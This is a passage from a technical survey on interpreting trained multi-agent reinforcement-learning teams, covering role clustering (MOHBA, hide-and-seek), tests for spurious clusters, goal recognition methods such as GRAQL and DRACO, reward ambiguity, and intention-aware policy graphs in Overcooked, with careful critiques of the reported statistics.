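Omidshafiei and colleagues also checked how much information about a team the joint code preserves. For each recording of the hill-climbing team, they calculated how far apart the agents were at the end and sorted these distances into five classes. They then used k-means to pick typical codes, described each recording by its similarity to them, and trained a small network to predict the class. The network was right for 54.27 percent of held-out recordings. With five classes based on the team's total reward instead, it was right for 60.98 percent.

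If the five classes contain equally many recordings, guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, so the codes retain a good deal of information about both quantities. The paper calls the spread classes "equal-sized bins", which could also mean that each covers an equal range of values. The classes might then be very uneven, and always naming the largest one would score above 20 percent, making the two accuracies less impressive. Recordings from neighboring moments of the same run may also be nearly identical, so if the researchers split the recordings at random and not by run, the network may have been tested on near copies of its training data.

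Anyone with the recordings can calculate the agents' final distances exactly, and the training program already has the reward, so neither quantity requires a code. The result therefore measures how much information the code kept. To show that the code improves on a simple description, a test would have to check whether it predicts something that positions and rewards do not.

The codes also reflect skill. Recordings with low, medium and high rewards tended to fall in different regions of MOHBA's code space, even though MOHBA never receives the reward. This is useful for following a team's progress, but a cluster that reflects low skill does not identify a role. The problem is larger in a task where two agents control the front and back legs of a simulated cheetah, because 92.69 percent of those recordings earned less than half of the highest reward in the data.

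In one cluster from a simulated ant with one agent per leg, one agent had learned a fairly good walking movement while the other three stood still, and the ant achieved a medium reward. The three still agents may have been supporting the walker, or they may have failed to learn. Only an experiment, such as making their legs limp, would show whether holding still helps.

### Hide-and-seek

The most demanding check used agents that other people had trained. In a game by the AI company OpenAI, two hiders and two seekers compete in an arena with boxes and a ramp that they can move and lock in place. OpenAI had published checkpoints, which are versions of the agents saved at different stages of training, and people had labelled the distinctive behavior of each. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose four, labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100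 episodes of 200 steps from each checkpoint, shuffled the 400 recordings, and trained MOHBA on them without the labels.

Plots of the codes showed clusters that matched the four labels well, both for the whole team and for individual agents. The seekers' codes for "running and chasing" lay far from the rest. Ramp defense was slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, although it follows ramp use in training. The researchers suggest that the seekers can't easily find the hiders during either fort building or ramp defense.

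Of all the evidence about MOHBA, this comes closest to showing a match with human categories, because people wrote the labels before MOHBA existed. The objects and agents also start in random places, so a memorized opening can't explain the clusters. But the researchers judged the match from plots, when they could have measured it with the adjusted Rand index between clusters and labels.

The labels also describe policies rather than roles. Each label applies to a whole checkpoint, so all four agents in a "fort building" recording have the same label, including the two seekers, who don't build forts. Any difference in the networks' behavior, such as how fast the agents move or how often they touch a box, is enough to separate the checkpoints. OpenAI published these checkpoints because their behavior was distinctive, which makes them easier to tell apart than four checkpoints from arbitrary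 points in training.

Finding roles inside a team would require looking within a single checkpoint. If one hider on the fort-building team fetched boxes while the other locked them in place, their local codes should form two clusters even though the same team produced every recording. Fetching would be a role that different agents can take up if, for example, whichever hider started nearer to the boxes fetched them. If hider 0 always did it, the role would give no information beyond the agent's number. No one had labelled the individual hiders in this way, so the hide-and-seek data can't confirm a division of labor even if MOHBA found one.

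### Clusters in data that have no groups

K-means returns the requested number of groups even when the points are spread uniformly, and the usual ways of choosing that number don't solve this problem.

*The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) applied several standard criteria to 200 points generated from three groups, two of which overlapped. The Calinski–Harabasz index gave nine groups, the Davies–Bouldin index six and the silhouette two. The Davies–Bouldin result deserves little weight, because Pérez-Reche apparently took the maximum of an index that researchers normally minimize, but the other two still disagree widely. All three criteria compare one division with another, so they cannot show that the data have no groups.

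Cluster spread isn't a reliable way to choose the number of clusters either. In the hill-climbing study, MOHBA's spread fell from 0.46 with four clusters to 0.31 with eight and 0.17 with sixteen. Smaller groups are almost always tighter, so the low spread with sixteen clusters isn't evidence that the team has sixteen ways of behaving. MOHBA's settings also affect the clusters. On the cheetah, increasing the length of the codes from four to eight tended to increase the number of joint clusters, and raising $\beta$ made clusters overlap more. The main clusters in the simpler games persisted through all these changes, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one particular setting.

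### Comparing with unstructured data

A null-data test asks whether the clusters are clearer than those that the same procedure finds in data without groups. Pérez-Reche's version starts by measuring $H_k$, the total squared distance of the points from the centers of their groups, when the algorithm forms $k$ groups. Adding a group reduces this total. If the data have three real groups, the reduction is large up to the third and small afterwards. The elbow statistic measures how abruptly the gains end, and Pérez-Reche's definition simplifies to

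$$\delta_k = \frac{H_{k-1} - H_k}{H_k - H_{k+1}} - 1.$$

Suppose the totals for one to four groups are 100, 60, 20 and 16. Going from two groups to three lowers the total by 40, and going from three to four lowers it by only 4, so $\delta_3 = 40/4 - 1 = 9$. Going from one group to two also lowers the total by 40, so $\delta_2 = 40/40 - 1 = 0$.

The test then generates reference data sets, for example 200, each with as many points as the original but without groups. One way is to draw each feature uniformly from its range in the real data. The algorithm clusters each reference set and computes the same statistic. If 3 of the 200 reach a value of 9 or more for three groups, the p-value is 3/200, or 0.015. Since the test runs for every candidate number of groups, it also needs a correction for the extra chances of a false positive.

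Pérez-Reche's test found some grouping in 22 of 100 sets of evenly scattered two-dimensional points without the correction, and in 3 with it. The gap statistic also compares the data with reference sets. A common rule for using it picks the number of groups with the largest gap, and this rule found more than one group in 89 of the 100 sets. A stricter rule did so in only one, but it also missed real groups, finding a single group in the example with three.

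The result also depends on the choice of reference data. In that example, both two and three groups were significant when the reference points came from a box around the data. When Pérez-Reche aligned the box with the directions in which the data vary most, only three groups remained significant, and after the correction neither kind of reference data gave any significant result. Another test, SigClust, compares the data with a single bell-shaped cloud. It rejected that reference for 73 of the 100 evenly scattered sets, which have no groups but aren't bell-shaped.

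Some researchers therefore reject the whole approach. *Response to* (2022), a reply in a dispute about subtypes of psychiatric disorders, calls defining a null model futile because there is no universal definition of a cluster or of a lack of structure. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) offers a more useful reading. If the real data do not cluster better than the null data, there is no evidence of clustering. If they do, the result is only as good as the argument that the null model describes the data as well as possible without groups. The objection shows that the choice of null data needs defending, but it hardly justifies skipping a test that can expose spurious clusters.

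A test of MOHBA's clusters would have to put the null data through the whole procedure, not just test the finished codes. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose a mixture of bell curves for the joint code because it produces distinct clusters, so the codes may clump even where behavior varies smoothly. A researcher could invent agents that walk from the starting point in directions spread evenly around the circle, train MOHBA on their recordings, and count the clusters. The hill-climbing clusters would almost certainly pass this test, since the real agents end up at three separate places. The outcome for the cheetah is much less certain.

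A different kind of null data would test for coordination. A researcher could pair agent 0 from one run's recording with agent 1 from another's, which would keep each agent's habits but remove any connection between the agents. In the game with two regions, if the three winning combinations are equally common, one in nine of these pairs would have both agents in B. These pairs would form a fourth cluster, and its absence from the real data would be evidence that the agents depend on each other. In the hill-climbing study, the artificial teams might look just like the real ones, which would mean that the joint clusters are only combinations of individual habits.

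### Clusters in teams of language models

More recently, *ExRole* applied the same kind of analysis to language models, and the number of clusters was again partly the researchers' decision. They grouped 323 records of agents' turns from 64 training episodes. For one set of questions, they fixed the number of roles at three because the team had three agents, although four and five groups were slightly better separated. For another, they used a criterion to choose between two, three and four. This gave four, the largest number allowed, and the team then used three of those roles. Three repetitions of the grouping agreed with adjusted Rand indices between 0.61 and 0.85, which the researchers call moderately stable. Because the repetitions all used the same records, they don't show whether newly trained teams would develop the same roles.

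Other studies cluster agents that were never trained as a team. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) sorted about 90,000 language-model agents on the MoltBook platform into six groups. The groups were cleanly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.914 out of 1. This score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. But group membership reveals almost nothing about most agents, because 93.5 percent of them were in a single group of barely active accounts. Another group had only one member. Knowing an agent's group gives about 0.4 bits of information on average, compared with 2.58 for six groups of equal size.

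Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had language models repeatedly decide whether to request a scarce resource. They sorted 154 agents from 43 experiments into three types: Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic. The names fit loosely, since the Opportunistic agents requested the resource in 85 percent of rounds and the Aggressive ones in only 59 percent. The instructions also account for part of the grouping. Of the agents told to be cautious, 58 percent were Conservative, so the prompt predicts much of the behavior that the label is supposed to explain.

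Differences between the three types were highly significant on every measure. Mori and Johnson warn against reading much into this, because they formed the types by clustering on those same measures, and because agents in the same experiment influence each other. They suggest testing the types on the number of successful requests, which they left out of the clustering. That would be a better test, but still a fairly weak one, because the number probably follows closely from how often an agent asks and how often it succeeds, and the clustering used both.

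## Goal recognition: choosing a trained agent's goal from a list

In goal recognition, people first list the goals an agent might have, and a program then picks the one that best explains what the agent did. MOHBA works in the opposite order, with people naming its clusters only after watching the recordings. If the experimenters gave the agent its goal, they can also check whether the program is right, which they can't do for a role cluster in ROMA or ACORM.

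A goal recognition problem consists of a description of the environment, a list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The program that solves it is called the recognizer. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) gives an example with lettered blocks, where the candidates are towers that spell RED, BED and SAD. The agent puts E on D, picks up R and puts R on E, so an observer can tell that the goal is RED. An observer who misses the last action has less evidence, since E on D is also the base of BED.

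Plan recognition infers the steps by which an agent pursues its goal, as well as the goal itself. Team plan recognition does this for several agents at once and often has to work out who is cooperating with whom. *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) reviews seven such systems. Four rely on a plan library, a collection of team plans prepared in advance. In two of these, the agents' recorded behavior is a table with a column for each agent and a row for each time step, and every library plan is a smaller table. The recognizer looks for plans that together cover each cell exactly once. If agents 1 and 2 carry a hose while agent 3 evacuates a building, a good explanation might combine a two-column plan for the hose with a one-column plan for the evacuation.

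The search grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can split into teams in 115,975 ways, before considering their goals. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports a proof that even a restricted version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Of the seven systems, six work only on finished recordings and one can follow a team while it acts.

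### One value function for each goal

Plan libraries and planners need a handwritten description of the environment, which is hard to produce for a game like StarCraft. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) replaces this description with training. Its method, GRAQL, learns a separate value function for each candidate goal, stored as a table that scores every action in every state. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, the action that reaches the goal scores 100, the right action one step earlier scores 90, and the one before that scores 81. GRAQL trains for only 500 episodes per goal because it uses the tables to distinguish between goals, not to play well.

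It then compares the observed behavior with each table, using one of three measures. The simplest, MaxUtil, adds up the table's scores for the observed actions. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, three steps from both goal A at one end and goal B at the other, and walks to A. The table for A gives 81 + 90 + 100 = 271. The table for B gives about 66 + 59 + 53 = 178, because each step leads away from B, so MaxUtil picks A.

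The other two measures use probabilities, which GRAQL gets by dividing each action's score by the total for that state. In the corridor, this turns 81 and 66 into 0.55 and 0.45, which hardly separates a good step from a bad one. With sharper policies, the three observed actions might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 under goal A and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 under goal B. The divergence point is the first step at which a policy gives the observed action a probability of 0.1 or less, and GRAQL picks the goal whose policy reaches that point last. Neither policy's probabilities fall that low here, so A and B tie.

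The third measure treats the recording as a policy that always takes the observed action, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each goal's policy and this one. The policy for A should be closer, because it puts less probability on other actions. But the printed formula adds up only the terms for observed actions, which gives −0.52 for A and −1.07 for B. The goal with the smallest distance is chosen, so this formula would pick B. The reported results are good, so the program presumably computes the full divergence.

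Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and navigation on a grid, with ten problems in each domain. Every problem had four candidate goals, deliberately similar ones. The recognizers saw between 10 percent of the steps and all of them. These are the average accuracies, with an older recognizer that runs a planner as the baseline:

| Domain | MaxUtil | Kullback–Leibler | Divergence point | Planner |
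|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Hanoi | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Grid | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The figures are less impressive than they look, because this kind of accuracy counts every rejected wrong goal as correct. With four candidates, a recognizer that names a single wrong goal still scores 0.5, and one that guesses scores 0.625 on average. On the grid, with 10 percent of the steps visible, MaxUtil had an accuracy of 0.80, which means that it found the true goal in six problems out of ten. The divergence point always included the true goal there, but it returned 2.8 of the four candidates on average, so its accuracy was 0.55.

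Mistakes in the observed behavior can also make goal recognition worse. When the researchers added two needless moves and two more to undo them, then hid half of the steps, the Kullback–Leibler measure fell to 0.62 on the blocks, while MaxUtil stayed at 0.95.

### DRACO and lists that change

A table needs a separate row for every state, so it can't handle images and is awkward for robot arms. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) presents DRACO, which instead trains a policy network for each goal, using the negative distance to the goal as the reward. DRACO can score a recording by how far each observed action lies from one sampled from the policy, or by how many standard deviations it lies from the policy's mean. If the policy for one goal would move an arm 2 cm on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, an observed movement of 3 cm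 is two standard deviations from the mean.

DRACO turns these distances into probabilities that add up to 1 over the list. With action probabilities, Bayes' rule does the same job. The three actions in the example have a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 under goal A and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 under goal B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand,

$$P(A \mid O) = \frac{0.504}{0.504 + 0.06} \approx 0.89.$$

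Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO in a grid world and on a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of two to four spheres. In two of the three grid layouts, an optimal agent could take six of its nine steps before its path revealed its goal. All recognizers still scored perfectly in the grid world when they saw at least half of the steps. In the hardest case, a map with lava, three candidate goals and 10 percent of the steps visible, DRACO's accuracy was 0.73 and GRAQL's was 0.53.

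An accuracy of 0.73 with three candidates means six correct answers out of ten. On the F-score, which rises when the recognizer includes the true goal and falls when it adds wrong ones, DRACO reached 0.60 on this map and the planner 0.87. So the paper's claim that DRACO dominates both other methods when few steps are visible doesn't hold here. DRACO's confidence, the gap between the two most probable goals as a share of the higher probability, averaged 81 percent even though it was wrong on four problems in ten. On the robot arm, DRACO matched or beat GRAQL, which had to work with a coarse grid of positions.

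Both methods need new training whenever someone adds a goal. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defined online dynamic goal recognition, in which the list of candidate goals changes while the recognizer is in use. Its example is a conference visitor on a day off, whose candidate goals are first towns, then attractions in one town, and then exhibits in one museum. The method learns value tables for a few base goals and combines them into a table for each new goal, giving more weight to base goals that lie in a similar direction. On an empty grid, its accuracy was 0.97, against 0.99 for GRAQL with full training. On a grid with two walls, it was 0.96, against 0.93 for GRAQL. Building the table for a new goal took 1.56 seconds instead of about eight minutes.

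In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) train a network to turn recordings into vectors, so that recordings leading to the same goal lie close together. Adding a goal then requires only one example recording and no value function. The recognizer returns the goal whose examples lie nearest to the recording it is given.

A later benchmark compares several of these methods. In Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, accuracy appears to be simply the share of recordings for which the recognizer named the right goal. GC-DRACO is a version of DRACO that uses one network for all goals and receives the goal as an input. The GRAML version shown here trains separate agents for its base goals. Each method saw either the first 30 percent of a recording or all of it:

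| Task | DRACO, 30% | DRACO, all | GC-DRACO, 30% | GC-DRACO, all | GRAML, 30% | GRAML, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Parking | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Four-room maze | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Maze with obstacle | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

GC-DRACO's accuracy in parking and in both mazes stays the same to every printed digit however many steps it observes. If it learned anything from the additional steps, some of its answers would almost certainly change. The problems have about five candidate goals on average, so an accuracy of 0.22 is roughly what guessing would achieve. Perhaps the single network behaves nearly the same whichever goal it receives. The failure is easy to spot only because the experimenters knew the true goals.

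### Whose behavior the recognizers saw

These accuracies depend on how closely the observed agents resembled the recognizer's policies. Amado and colleagues used recordings from a planner, which mostly found an optimal route to the goal, rather than recordings of trained agents.

Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO more fairly by training the observed agents separately, with a different learning algorithm from the one that trained DRACO's policies. Shamir and Mirsky took a similar precaution on continuous tasks with expert examples, using one algorithm to produce the examples and another to produce the observed recordings. But in the 2025 benchmark, Shamir and colleagues used the same collection of pretrained agents to generate the recordings and to support the recognizers. They added noise to the recordings, but a recognizer may still have been comparing an agent with a noisy version of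 the same agent.

Even DRACO's observed agents were trained only for the test, each to reach one of the goals on the list. A harder test would use agents that other people had trained for their own purposes, as Omidshafiei and colleagues did when they analyzed OpenAI's hide-and-seek players. Such agents could reach a familiar goal by an unfamiliar route. In the hill-climbing study, agents from different runs of the same training went to different hills. A recognizer whose policy for a goal has learned one route may give that goal a low probability when an agent takes another route to it.

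None of these tests shows that recognition beats a simple description either. In a grid world, an obvious alternative is to choose the candidate goal nearest to the agent's last observed position. Nageris and colleagues compared DRACO with GRAQL and a planner but not with a rule of this kind.

### Recognizing a trained team

Very little work applies goal recognition to teams trained by reinforcement learning. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, know of no earlier method that uses learned policies to infer hidden teams and their goals together, and their own test is small.

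Four agents stack blocks in two teams of two, and each team has its own seven blocks. A goal is a tower of two, three or four blocks in a given order, so each team has 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals. The agents can split into two pairs in three ways, and either pair can have either set of blocks, which makes six possible team assignments. A complete explanation specifies the team assignment and both teams' goals, so there are 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 explanations to consider at every step.

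One policy network serves for all of them. It receives the state of the blocks, the identity of the agent, a candidate team and a candidate goal, and outputs probabilities for the agent's actions. It also receives the actions that earlier members of the candidate team took at the same step, so that it can account for coordination. The score of an explanation is the sum of the logarithms of the observed actions' probabilities, over all agents and steps:

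$$S(h) = \sum_{t} \sum_{i} \log \max\big(\pi(a^i_t \mid o^i_t(h), c^i_t(h)),\, 10^{-10}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the explanation, $o^i_t(h)$ the input for agent $i$ under that explanation and $c^i_t(h)$ the actions of its supposed teammates. The floor of $10^{-10}$ keeps an impossible action from making the score minus infinity. The score also drops by 2 points for each team whose supposed goal remains unmet at the end.

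Each team's score doesn't depend on the other team's goal, so the recognizer can score teams separately and add the results. The recognizer can skip a way of forming teams if its best possible total is lower than the score of the tenth-best explanation found so far. At the last step, the recognizer built 10 complete explanations instead of 7.15 million, and the whole process ran 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive search.

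The recognizer found the right teams and goals in every recording, but there were only five recordings at each of four noise levels. It identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but the teams have separate blocks, so an onlooker could also sort the agents by noting which blocks each one handles. It took 6.4 steps to identify the goals, and recordings without noise lasted 7.0 steps on average. By then the towers are nearly complete, so the recognizer gives little advance warning. The recordings apparently came from the same policy that did the scoring.

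The method would be hard to carry over to a StarCraft team. The agents in SMAC share one reward, so they are all on one team, and the interesting question is whether one Marine is trying to draw fire while another is trying to kill the enemy Medivac. A researcher could list both goals, invent a reward for each and train the matching policies. But no one gave the Marines those goals, so there would be no correct answer to check against. Scoring each group separately would also fit poorly, because a decoy's job makes sense only in relation to what the rest of the team is doing.

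### When the true goal is missing from the list

A recognizer compares candidates with one another, so it returns one of them whether or not the true goal is on the list. In the example, goal A got a probability of 0.89. Suppose the agent was pursuing a third goal, C, that was not on the list. The observed actions and their probabilities under A and B would be the same, so A would still get 0.89. If C had been on the list and its policy had given each of the three actions a probability of 0.95, their joint probability under C would have been 0.857, and A would have dropped to 0.35.

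A high probability doesn't mean that A fits well. If every probability in the example were ten times smaller, so that A gave the actions 0.08, 0.07 and 0.09, the result would still be 0.89, because dividing by the total removes the common factor.

Researchers know about this limitation. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the usual formulation "bakes into the definition the assumption" that the list contains the true goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) includes this assumption in its formal definition, and DRACO's definition requires the list to be exhaustive. Online dynamic goal recognition has the same problem, because the answer must still come from the current list. According to *GRAIL* (2026), recognizing goals outside the list requires additional tools, such as novelty detection or goal discovery. People can also propose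 new goals and check them against recorded behavior, as with intention-aware policy graphs.

Adding "none of these" to the list partly solves this problem. This candidate could be an agent that picks at random from five available actions, so any sequence of three actions has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. With the original figures, A would still get 0.88. With the figures ten times smaller, A would fall to 0.06 and "none of these" would rise to 0.93. The extra candidate serves the same purpose as null data in a test of clusters and has the same weakness, because the result depends on how one models the absence of a goal. It also can't reveal a missing goal that lies in the same direction as A, because the agent's steps would fit A too.

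Choosing a goal from a list also assumes that the agent has one. A blind Medivac on MMM2 replays a memorized schedule, but a recognizer with "protect the wounded" and "attack the enemy" on its list would still have to assign it one of those goals.

### Many rewards for the same behavior

Even a complete recording of an agent's behavior and a complete list of candidate goals may not be enough to identify its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is maximizing by observing its behavior, but there are always many rewards that explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behavior equally good, so it is consistent with anything an agent does. Doubling a reward also leaves the best behavior unchanged.

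Potential-based shaping gives a much larger family of examples. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to each state $s$, and replace the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. When the rewards along a path are added up with discounting, the potential that one step adds cancels against the potential that the next step subtracts. Only the potential of the first state remains, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. Every path from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best path stays the best.

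Suppose a Medivac earns 10 for reaching an exit and can fly there directly or stop on the way beside a wounded Marine. With a discount of 0.9, the direct flight is worth 10 and the detour 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the Marine's position has a potential of 20 and every other place has a potential of zero, flying to the Marine earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, and leaving him subtracts 20. The detour is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = 9, and the direct flight is still worth 10. Someone who read the second reward might say that the Medivac wants to visit the wounded, but a perfectly trained Medivac flies directly to the exit under both rewards.

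These two rewards can't be distinguished from recordings of perfect play, even on a different map, because the cancellation doesn't depend on how the units move. The difference doesn't affect an agent that already plays perfectly, but it can affect one that is still learning. An agent that discovers the gain of 18 before the penalty of 20 may visit Marines for a while.

Other ambiguities are more serious because they have consequences, as with the Medivac that flies forward for the wounded and the one that does so on a fixed schedule. A third kind arises when the recognizer has seen few actions, because many goals then remain possible, as *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Seeing more actions may resolve this, but it won't distinguish the two Medivacs if every battle unfolds the same way.

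### When a good prediction is enough

In reply to the problem of multiple rewards, Amado and colleagues call the actor's rewards redundant for recognition, because a recognizer needs to know which goal fits the behavior, not what motivates it. Their example is a kitchen robot that fetches utensils. If it recognizes that a person is making soup, it can bring a ladle whether the person is hungry or paid to cook. Similarly, Nageris and colleagues don't require DRACO's policies to be optimal. The policy for a goal only has to resemble the behavior of an agent pursuing that goal more than that of agents pursuing the other goals.

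This defense is sound as long as the aim is to predict what the agent will do next under conditions much like those in the recordings, the list covers the likely goals, and an occasional mistake does little harm, as with a wrong spoon. DRACO's overconfidence on the lava map would be a problem wherever someone acts on the stated probability.

Choosing a trained agent's goal from a list is not enough when the conditions change or the agent keeps learning. It is also not enough to show that the goal drives the behavior. Showing that requires an intervention, such as moving the only wounded Marine to the other side of the map to see whether the Medivac follows.

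## Intention-aware policy graphs: testing goals that people propose

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) ask people to propose an agent's goals, then check each goal separately against recordings of the agent. This check can reject every proposal, whereas a goal recognizer, which also relies on people to propose goals, picks one from its list even when none fits. The check requires neither the agent's network nor its reward.

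The test case is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. A cook puts three onions into a pot, waits for the soup to cook, scoops it into a dish and delivers it at a service tile. Both cooks get the same score for a delivery. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion, fill a pot or serve soup.

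### Building the graph by counting

A policy graph summarizes an agent's behavior. Each node is a type of situation, and the arrows leaving it show what the agent did there and which situation followed. A person defines the situations by choosing predicates, which are simple statements about the game such as "the cook holds a dish" or "the pot is finished". The simplest set for Overcooked covers what the cook holds, the state of each pot, and the next action toward each important item.

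A program then counts events in the recordings to estimate $P(s)$, the share of time the agent spent in situation $s$, and $P(s', a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and ends up in $s'$. Multiplying these probabilities along a path assumes that the next step depends only on the current situation, not on how the agent got there.

More detailed predicates leave fewer examples of each situation, but coarser ones lump together situations in which the cook behaves differently. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, so each graph had at most 600,000 steps of data. The richest description, from *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), adds the partner's position and what the partner is holding. In a kitchen with one pot, it allows 3,981,312 combinations, though many of these can't occur.

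Since 2017, researchers have used policy graphs to answer questions such as when a robot takes a certain action. The answers described only the circumstances at the time. But people usually explain actions by their purpose. For example, someone who puts a pot on the hob will say she is making pasta, not that the hob was free.

### From a desire to an intention

The person who wants an explanation first proposes a desire, which is a pair:

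$$d = \langle S_d, a_d \rangle$$

$S_d$ is the set of situations in which the agent could fulfil the desire immediately, and $a_d$ is the action that would do so. For delivering soup, $S_d$ contains the situations in which the cook holds soup and faces the service tile, and $a_d$ is "interact". At this stage the desire is only the observer's hypothesis. Two probabilities give it a first check:

$$P(s \in S_d) = \sum_{s \in S_d} P(s), \qquad P(a_d \mid s \in S_d) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_d} P(a_d \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(s \in S_d)}$$

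The first is how often the agent has the opportunity, and the second is how often it takes it. Most of the time there is no immediate opportunity, so the method also works backwards from $S_d$ to earlier situations:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last}(p))$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$ that lead from $s$ to a situation in $S_d$ without fulfilling the desire on the way. $P(p)$ is the product of the probabilities along the path, and $\text{last}(p)$ is the situation where it ends. $I_d(s)$ is therefore the probability, according to the graph, that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire.

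The observer also sets a commitment threshold $C$ between 0 and 1. If $I_d(s)$ is at least $C$, the method says that the agent intends $d$ in situation $s$. Writing $S(I_d)$ for the set of all such situations, two measures describe the result:

$$\text{interpretability} = \sum_{s \in S(I_d)} P(s), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{s \in S(I_d)} I_d(s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s \in S(I_d)} P(s)}$$

Interpretability is the share of time for which the method can attribute an intention to the agent. Reliability is the average probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the method has attributed it.

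Suppose that 50 short recordings each start with a cook who holds a dish in front of a finished pot. They contain 200 steps in total:

| Situation | Steps | Share of time | What happened next | $I_d$ for delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish: holds a dish at the pot | 50 | 0.25 | 40 took soup, 10 put the dish down | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Soup: holds soup, away from the tile | 40 | 0.20 | 30 reached the tile, 10 put the soup down | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 |
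| Tile: holds soup at the service tile | 30 | 0.15 | 24 delivered, 6 put the soup down | 0.80 |
| Idle: holds nothing | 80 | 0.40 | Stayed idle until the end | 0 |

The threshold determines how much of this behavior counts as intentional:

| $C$ | Situations with the intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Tile | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | Soup, Tile | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | Dish, Soup, Tile | 0.60 | 0.60 |

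An observer who sets a high threshold gets few explanations, most of which turn out to be right. Lowering the threshold lets the observer explain more of the cook's time, but the explanations are wrong more often.

### Paths without a time limit

The formula puts no limit on the length of a path, which matters for agents that repeat a task. Suppose that the idle cook always fetched another dish and returned to a finished pot. From the Dish situation it delivers directly with probability 0.48 and otherwise starts again, so $I_d = 0.48 + 0.52\,I_d$, which gives $I_d = 1$. The value is also 1 in the other situations, so by this formula the cook would intend to deliver soup at every moment, even while putting soup down.

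In practice a cutoff prevents this. The program works backwards one step at a time and drops any contribution below a small number, usually 0.0001. On the simplest description, the next step of one trained cook has an average entropy (uncertainty) of 2.13 bits, so a typical path falls below the cutoff after roughly six or seven steps. The true reach is probably somewhat longer because the program merges actions that lead to the same situation. Still, the intention value seems to measure whether the agent will fulfil the desire soon, and how soon depends partly on the cutoff. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues present the cutoff as a way to stop the calculation and do not report results for other values.

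### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

With intention values in the graph, a program can answer three questions about any situation.

The answer to "What do you intend to do?" lists every desire whose value reaches the threshold. In the example with $C = 0.5$, the answer is "deliver soup (0.60)" in the Soup situation, and there is no answer in the Dish situation.

The answer to "How do you plan to do it?" is a path through the graph. The simple version always moves to the next situation with the highest intention value. From Dish, this path is to take the soup, walk to the tile, and interact. Because this plan is optimistic, a second version samples random continuations from the graph and labels each a success or a failure.

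"Why are you taking this action?" compares the intention value before and after:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\,I_d(s') - I_d(s)$$

Taking the soup raises the value from 0.48 to 0.60, so with the threshold $C = 0.4$ the program would report that the action furthers delivery by 0.12. If the change isn't positive, the action may still be a gamble, and the program reports how likely an increase is and how high the value would then be. If no intention reaches the threshold, the action counts as unintentional.

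In an example from the 2025 paper, a trained cook in a cramped kitchen called Simple holds a dish in front of a finished pot, with its partner to the southwest. The cook's intention to serve is 0.505, and interacting raises it by 0.08. With a threshold of 0.51, the cook would have been assigned no intention. The 2024 paper analyzed what appears to be the same moment without any predicates about the partner and found a value of 0.82. So a cook's measured intention can drop from fairly clear to barely present when the observer adds a predicate.

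### Results in the kitchens

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained agents for five kitchens and compared three kinds of pairs: two cooks that had learned together from scratch, a cook that had learned to imitate human players with one that had learned to work with it, and a trained cook with one that acted at random. In the Simple kitchen, these pairs averaged 388, 251 and 22 points per episode, respectively.

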